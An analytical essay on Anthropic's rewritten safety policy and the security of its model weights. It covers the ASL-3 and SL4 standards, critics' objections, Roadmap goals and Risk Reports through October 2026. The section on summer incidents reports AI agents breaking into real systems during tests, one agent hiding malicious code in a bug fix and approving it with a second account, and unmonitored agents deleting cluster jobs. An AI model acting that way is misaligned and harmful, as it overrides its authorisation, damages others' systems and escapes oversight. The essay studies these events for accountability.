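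### Whether the focus on weights was a mistake

Karnofsky credits the old policy with building up Anthropic's security staff and effort, but he questions where some of that effort went. To meet ASL-3, the company concentrated on a handful of measures, above all limits on how fast data can leave its systems. He considers those limits a fairly good bet but worries that they took effort away from the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that protect a company against all kinds of attack. He takes some responsibility for the emphasis on weights, which he still considers extremely important.

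This account of how a public target can distort priorities is plausible, but it is a better argument for changing the measures than for dropping the goal. States exploit ordinary weaknesses too, so a company aiming for SL4 would have to make most of the small improvements anyway. The new plan is also open to a similar criticism. Karnofsky complains that preparing for ASL-4 meant choosing long shots that would probably waste resources, yet Anthropic now promises "moonshot" research into unconventional security.

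He also describes confusion inside the company about what ASL-3 required. Some staff thought Anthropic was trying to stop even technically skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, a goal he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard did not cover these employees. He believes Anthropic "probably" meets this less demanding standard, even without the limits on outgoing data.

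Outsiders had already argued in 2025 about whether Anthropic met ASL-3 at all. The dispute began when Anthropic excluded employees with access to the relevant systems from the standard about a week before announcing that it had put ASL-3 in place. One critic suspected that the company's security had fallen short of the earlier wording, since the timing of the change was otherwise hard to explain. The critic also offered innocent explanations, for example that Anthropic might have used stricter temporary measures that were too expensive to keep. Outsiders could not check which explanation was correct.

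Habryka raised a different objection, that Anthropic had promised protection it did not have. Anthropic had listed corporate espionage teams among the attackers that ASL-3 should stop, but copies of Claude's weights sit in data centres run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A team at one of those companies could get physical access to the machines if an executive backed it. Habryka thought an attempt unlikely, putting the chance at about 6% within a year for the three companies together.

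An Anthropic employee replied that people at a cloud provider who have such access count as insiders, whom the standard excludes. The employee added that this kind of theft matters little for models whose main danger is helping individuals or small terrorist groups. Habryka answered that nobody he had asked outside Anthropic read "insiders" that way. He estimated that this reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the standard, whereas readers had assumed 50 to 100. The employee agreed to press for clearer wording in the next version.

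Habryka has the better case on the policy's wording, because the policy lists "internal employees" among the groups it covers and treats outside suppliers separately. Anthropic's answer about the danger is reasonable for models at the ASL-3 level. The dispute shows that Anthropic and its readers understood a written, supposedly detailed standard very differently, but it does not establish that anyone stole weights or could easily have done so. Habryka later included parts of ASL-3 when he judged Anthropic's security commitments unachievable, and Karnofsky took the general difficulty of writing such standards as a reason to put less detail in the next policy.

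### Why Anthropic did not wait

Anthropic could have kept the requirement for security against theft by states and used the old policy's escape clause if a careless competitor went ahead. Since the company says the situation it fears has not yet arisen, it is fair to ask why it gave up the requirement early.

Karnofsky does not think waiting would obviously have been wrong, but he objects on practical grounds that staff would have had two incompatible plans, one listing the safeguards needed to make the risks very low and the other what the company could realistically build. To avoid confusion, leaders would have had to tell everyone to ignore the official requirements and work from the Roadmap, which would have removed much of the benefit of keeping those requirements.

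He also doubts that using the clause would have alarmed anyone. He expects a long period in which Anthropic can no longer show that its models are safe but cannot convince others that they are dangerous. He thinks that if Anthropic invoked the clause then, governments would do nothing, and other developers would learn that they could drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. He preferred to revise the policy openly and in advance, especially because the last possible moment might come soon.

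Williams and Freund reach a similar conclusion by comparing three options. Anthropic could keep the pause commitment and actually pause, but it would then fall behind and, in its own view, lose its ability to do safety research. It could keep the commitment and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why, and add other measures. They prefer the third option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company will not follow.

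Their objection to the escape clause applies to the new policy too. Anthropic can still defend a risky release by arguing that its models add little to the danger from competitors, although it must now make that argument in a Risk Report. Williams and Freund also argue that Anthropic lost a stronger starting point by not waiting. The old policy started from strong safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if competitors did not match them, whereas the new one starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen only if others do so or if it has a clear lead. When the evidence about competitors is unclear, as Anthropic expects it often will be, the safeguards stay at the level where they started.

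The three options also concern pausing, but a company can work towards SL4 without stopping all development until it gets there. Williams and Freund suggest elsewhere in their analysis that Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing or investment for its Roadmap goals. A similar commitment for SL4 would have bound the company to a measurable effort, whatever its competitors did, while letting it admit that it might not reach the standard in time.

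## How the new policy has worked in practice

Williams and Freund published their analysis within weeks of the rewrite. They feared that people would trust Anthropic less, that other developers would weaken their own commitments, and that the company would be assessing its own work. They also stressed that Anthropic had not lowered any protection already in place. Karnofsky expected achievable public goals to drive more security work than the old standard had. By late October 2026, Anthropic had worked under the new policy for eight months, long enough to test some of these predictions.

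### The security goals

Anthropic (2026) sets itself dated goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap and logs changes to them. Five of the goals concern theft of model weights or tampering with them.

| Goal | Target date | Anthropic's account as of 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin one to three "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Completed by 2 April, with two projects |
| Prototype of Anthropic's work under extreme security, Phase 1 | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | "Broadly achieved", without a focus on physical security |
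| Prototype for checking which weights produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Achieved |
| Central records of all critical AI development, searched by AI for threats | 1 January 2027 | Not yet due |
| A "strong majority" of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Not yet due; data-centre and platform security added in October |

The extreme-security prototype matters most for SL4 because it could show what such protection costs in practice. Anthropic planned to simulate isolated networks, limited remote connections and matching physical security at very small scale. Phase 1 was to list the necessary components and provide a first analysis of costs and timelines. Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic postponed this work by four and a half months and moved the resources to its list of ordinary improvements. It also said early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks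 were feasible within one to two years, when it thinks powerful AI may arrive.

In October Anthropic reported that it had built prototype environments, run workloads in them to measure lost productivity, and drawn up the inventory. It had begun putting the listed controls into production and planned to run some of its model-serving systems in isolated environments soon. It had not focused on physical security, "in favor of other work". Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the archive of finished goals, lists the project as completed. That status is defensible, since Phase 1 required only an inventory and an analysis. But the October update gives no cost or timeline, and an outsider would need both to judge whether SL4 is out of reach for one company.

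The other project lets Anthropic check that an output came from a particular set of weights. Anthropic now signs all model outputs in its internal traffic and has caught one harmless fault that way. This protects against an intruder who secretly alters a model, but not against one who copies it.

Anthropic writes in the Roadmap that its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. The SL4 recommendation would apply at roughly that level of ability, but the broadest of the remaining security goals is not due until July 2027.

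Karnofsky's prediction looks partly right. Anthropic moved effort from an exotic project to the small improvements he thought the old standard had crowded out, and some controls have reached production. Nobody can say how much the company would have done in the same months with ASL-4 still in force. Success is also harder to see for theft than for misuse, and the updates on the security goals contain no measurement like the one Anthropic made for its bioweapons filters. In that test, Anthropic compared an automated system for finding weaknesses in the filters with the best human submissions on 24 pairings of question and filter, and the system did better on 23 and tied on one.

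### State attackers in the Risk Reports

In its February *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, Anthropic still leaves targeted state attacks outside the scope of ASL-3, explaining that defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

Anthropic lists ten controls that it already has, including the two-person approvals and limits on outgoing data described earlier. Staff computers run only approved software, and holders of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Sensitive systems also reject requests from outside approved networks, so a stolen credential should be useless on the thief's own machines.

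Anthropic published its second report on 14 August. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review of the 186-page document on the security blog rud.is, the company lists the same ten controls and still excludes states. It adds that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, currently meets that standard. The admission about itself deserves more weight than the claim about its competitors, because Anthropic says it often cannot assess their safeguards. Anthropic also withheld caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which ones. In February it had marked a redaction beside only one.

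Anthropic expects protecting its model weights from states to get harder. It is adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, and models are improving faster than defences. It is also closing easier routes to its models' abilities, for instance by checking customers more strictly and making it harder to train a rival model on Claude's outputs. This makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

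The distinction between states and other attackers may not be reliable either. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, states that AI "has collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individual ones. ASL-3 depends on that gap. If criminals can now do what only states could do before, ASL-3 has to stop stronger attackers than Anthropic had in mind when it defined the standard.

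### Whether a model has crossed an SL4 threshold

Anthropic judged in February, June, August and September that its models had not crossed the thresholds it assessed, so the SL4 recommendation has not yet applied to the company. In the February report, Anthropic reasoned that its models did not need the corresponding safeguards because they fell short of both thresholds.

The February evidence on automated research was already thin. Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's best model, scored 0.613 on an internal research test. Once a score reached 0.6, Anthropic could no longer use the test to rule out that a model matched an entry-level researcher. The company also surveyed 16 technical staff, none of whom thought it likely that the model could replace such a researcher within three months, even with better tools. Fully automating research is much harder than replacing an entry-level researcher,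 so Anthropic's conclusion may well have been right. But METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, criticised the argument's rigour in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

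The February results on novel weapons were mixed. Opus 4.6 scored 0.60 on a test of creative biological engineering, where human PhDs scored 0.14. In another trial, PhD-level experts trying to work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus made an average of 5.6 critical errors. Anthropic treats an average of 1.8 or more as grounds for ruling out the danger.

The test results may understate what a thief could do with the model. Anthropic had removed some material from the training data to make the model less dangerous, which somewhat reduced its abilities. It concedes that a sophisticated attacker with the weights could plausibly restore those abilities by fine-tuning.

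Mythos 5 made the judgement on weapons harder. In the June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but found that it had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold. Both findings can be true under the test Anthropic adopted in May, which is whether a model can replace scarce specialists. They would have been harder to reconcile under the February version, which used the broader phrase "significantly help" but also required far greater potential harm. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) accepts that replacing specialists is a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic will overlook other ways a model could help.

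According to rud.is, Fable 5, the more widely available model, has the same weights as the less available one but broader filters. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have the model that Anthropic considers useful to well-resourced attackers.

In August, Anthropic still judged that the research threshold had not been crossed. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company saying it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements. Model 2, an unreleased system, scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with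 50.3% for Mythos 5. In September's card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic again judged that the weapons threshold had not been crossed and saw no sustained doubling of AI progress.

These findings depend increasingly on judgement. Anthropic had acknowledged on 10 February that ruling out even the lower research threshold in the old policy required assessments "more subjective than we would like". thezvi expects the company to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat a model as having crossed it if the danger is obvious. That is a fairly generous view of Anthropic's judgement, but it implies that the written threshold would have little effect on what the company does.

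### The summer incidents

The security failures that drew the most attention in 2026 involved models breaking into other people's systems. On 30 July Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computers during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, attributes these cases to a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment, which gave the models internet access. Anthropic had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests.

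The UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate case on 4 August. It had run one challenge 122 times with several models, this time deliberately giving them internet access. In ten runs, the models took a total of 19 actions against real targets, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious incident, an agent hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for an open-source project and used a second account to approve it.

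In response to the incidents, Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Those steps reduce the chance that a model attacks someone during a test, but they don't make the weights harder for a state to steal. The incidents are not evidence that anyone stole the weights.

The incidents raise doubts about whether Anthropic would notice a theft. It found its three cases in a review of 141,006 test runs. The office of US Rep. Casar asked in a follow-up letter whether these were the only ones and which internal systems a compromised model could reach. The August report contains another case, in which agents running without permission checks or monitoring deleted a large number of jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Staff learned of the agents only because of the deletions. Anthropic says new controls would very likely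 have prevented this, but its monitoring still does not cover all use of sensitive clusters.

A breach in April came closer to theft. Contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic learned of the breach from an outside tip and cut off access within 90 minutes. The contractors took no weights, so this ended their access to the models.

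### Trust, imitation and self-grading

Anthropic's disclosures have restored some of one prominent critic's confidence in its candour, but not in its promises about future behaviour. After Anthropic rewrote the policy, thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had "almost no meaningful commitments" left about releasing models. By August he admitted that he had been wrong to doubt the Risk Reports, which contained alarming information that Anthropic did not have to disclose. But he no longer takes such policies literally.

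There is much less evidence on whether other companies have copied the change. Eleven other companies had adopted frameworks like Anthropic's by early 2026. Williams and Freund worried that some would drop commitments without adding reports like Anthropic's new ones, but they wrote too soon to see how the companies responded. It remains unsettled whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind has since relaxed its plans for dealing with theft by states, and weaker wording alone would not prove that either had copied Anthropic. Anthropic has promised to try to match better protections elsewhere, but if it is right that no developer can yet stop such theft, there are no SL4-level protections for it to match.

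Regulators have adopted the reporting part of these policies. Williams and Freund compare the Risk Reports with the catastrophic-risk reports that California requires each quarter and the safety and security reports under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They also wanted Anthropic to campaign harder for regulation. In June, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, which proposes that developers test for catastrophic risks, show how they have reduced them, and answer to a government agency with power to act. Anthropic counts this as meeting its Roadmap goal on policy. The proposal answers part of the criticism, though getting it enacted would be harder.

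Anthropic still mostly grades itself. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report but did not. METR's review of the February report covered automated research, not weight security. One outside test did produce the kind of evidence that a company's own description of its controls cannot provide. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, only some of which Anthropic had fixed by August.

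A failure that Anthropic disclosed in August shows why such checks matter. The new policy kept the ASL-3 protections, as Williams and Freund said, but some of them were not working. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 contractors had some 133 million exchanges with Anthropic's models without the filters that block dangerous biology. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have caught. During that period, Anthropic published its February report, which described the filters and the company's regular tests to check that they worked consistently across platforms. Anthropic later reviewed the surviving transcripts and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

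Anthropic could be mistaken about its weight security in the same way, and might be less likely to find out. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original file in place and can run the copy where Anthropic has no transcripts to review.
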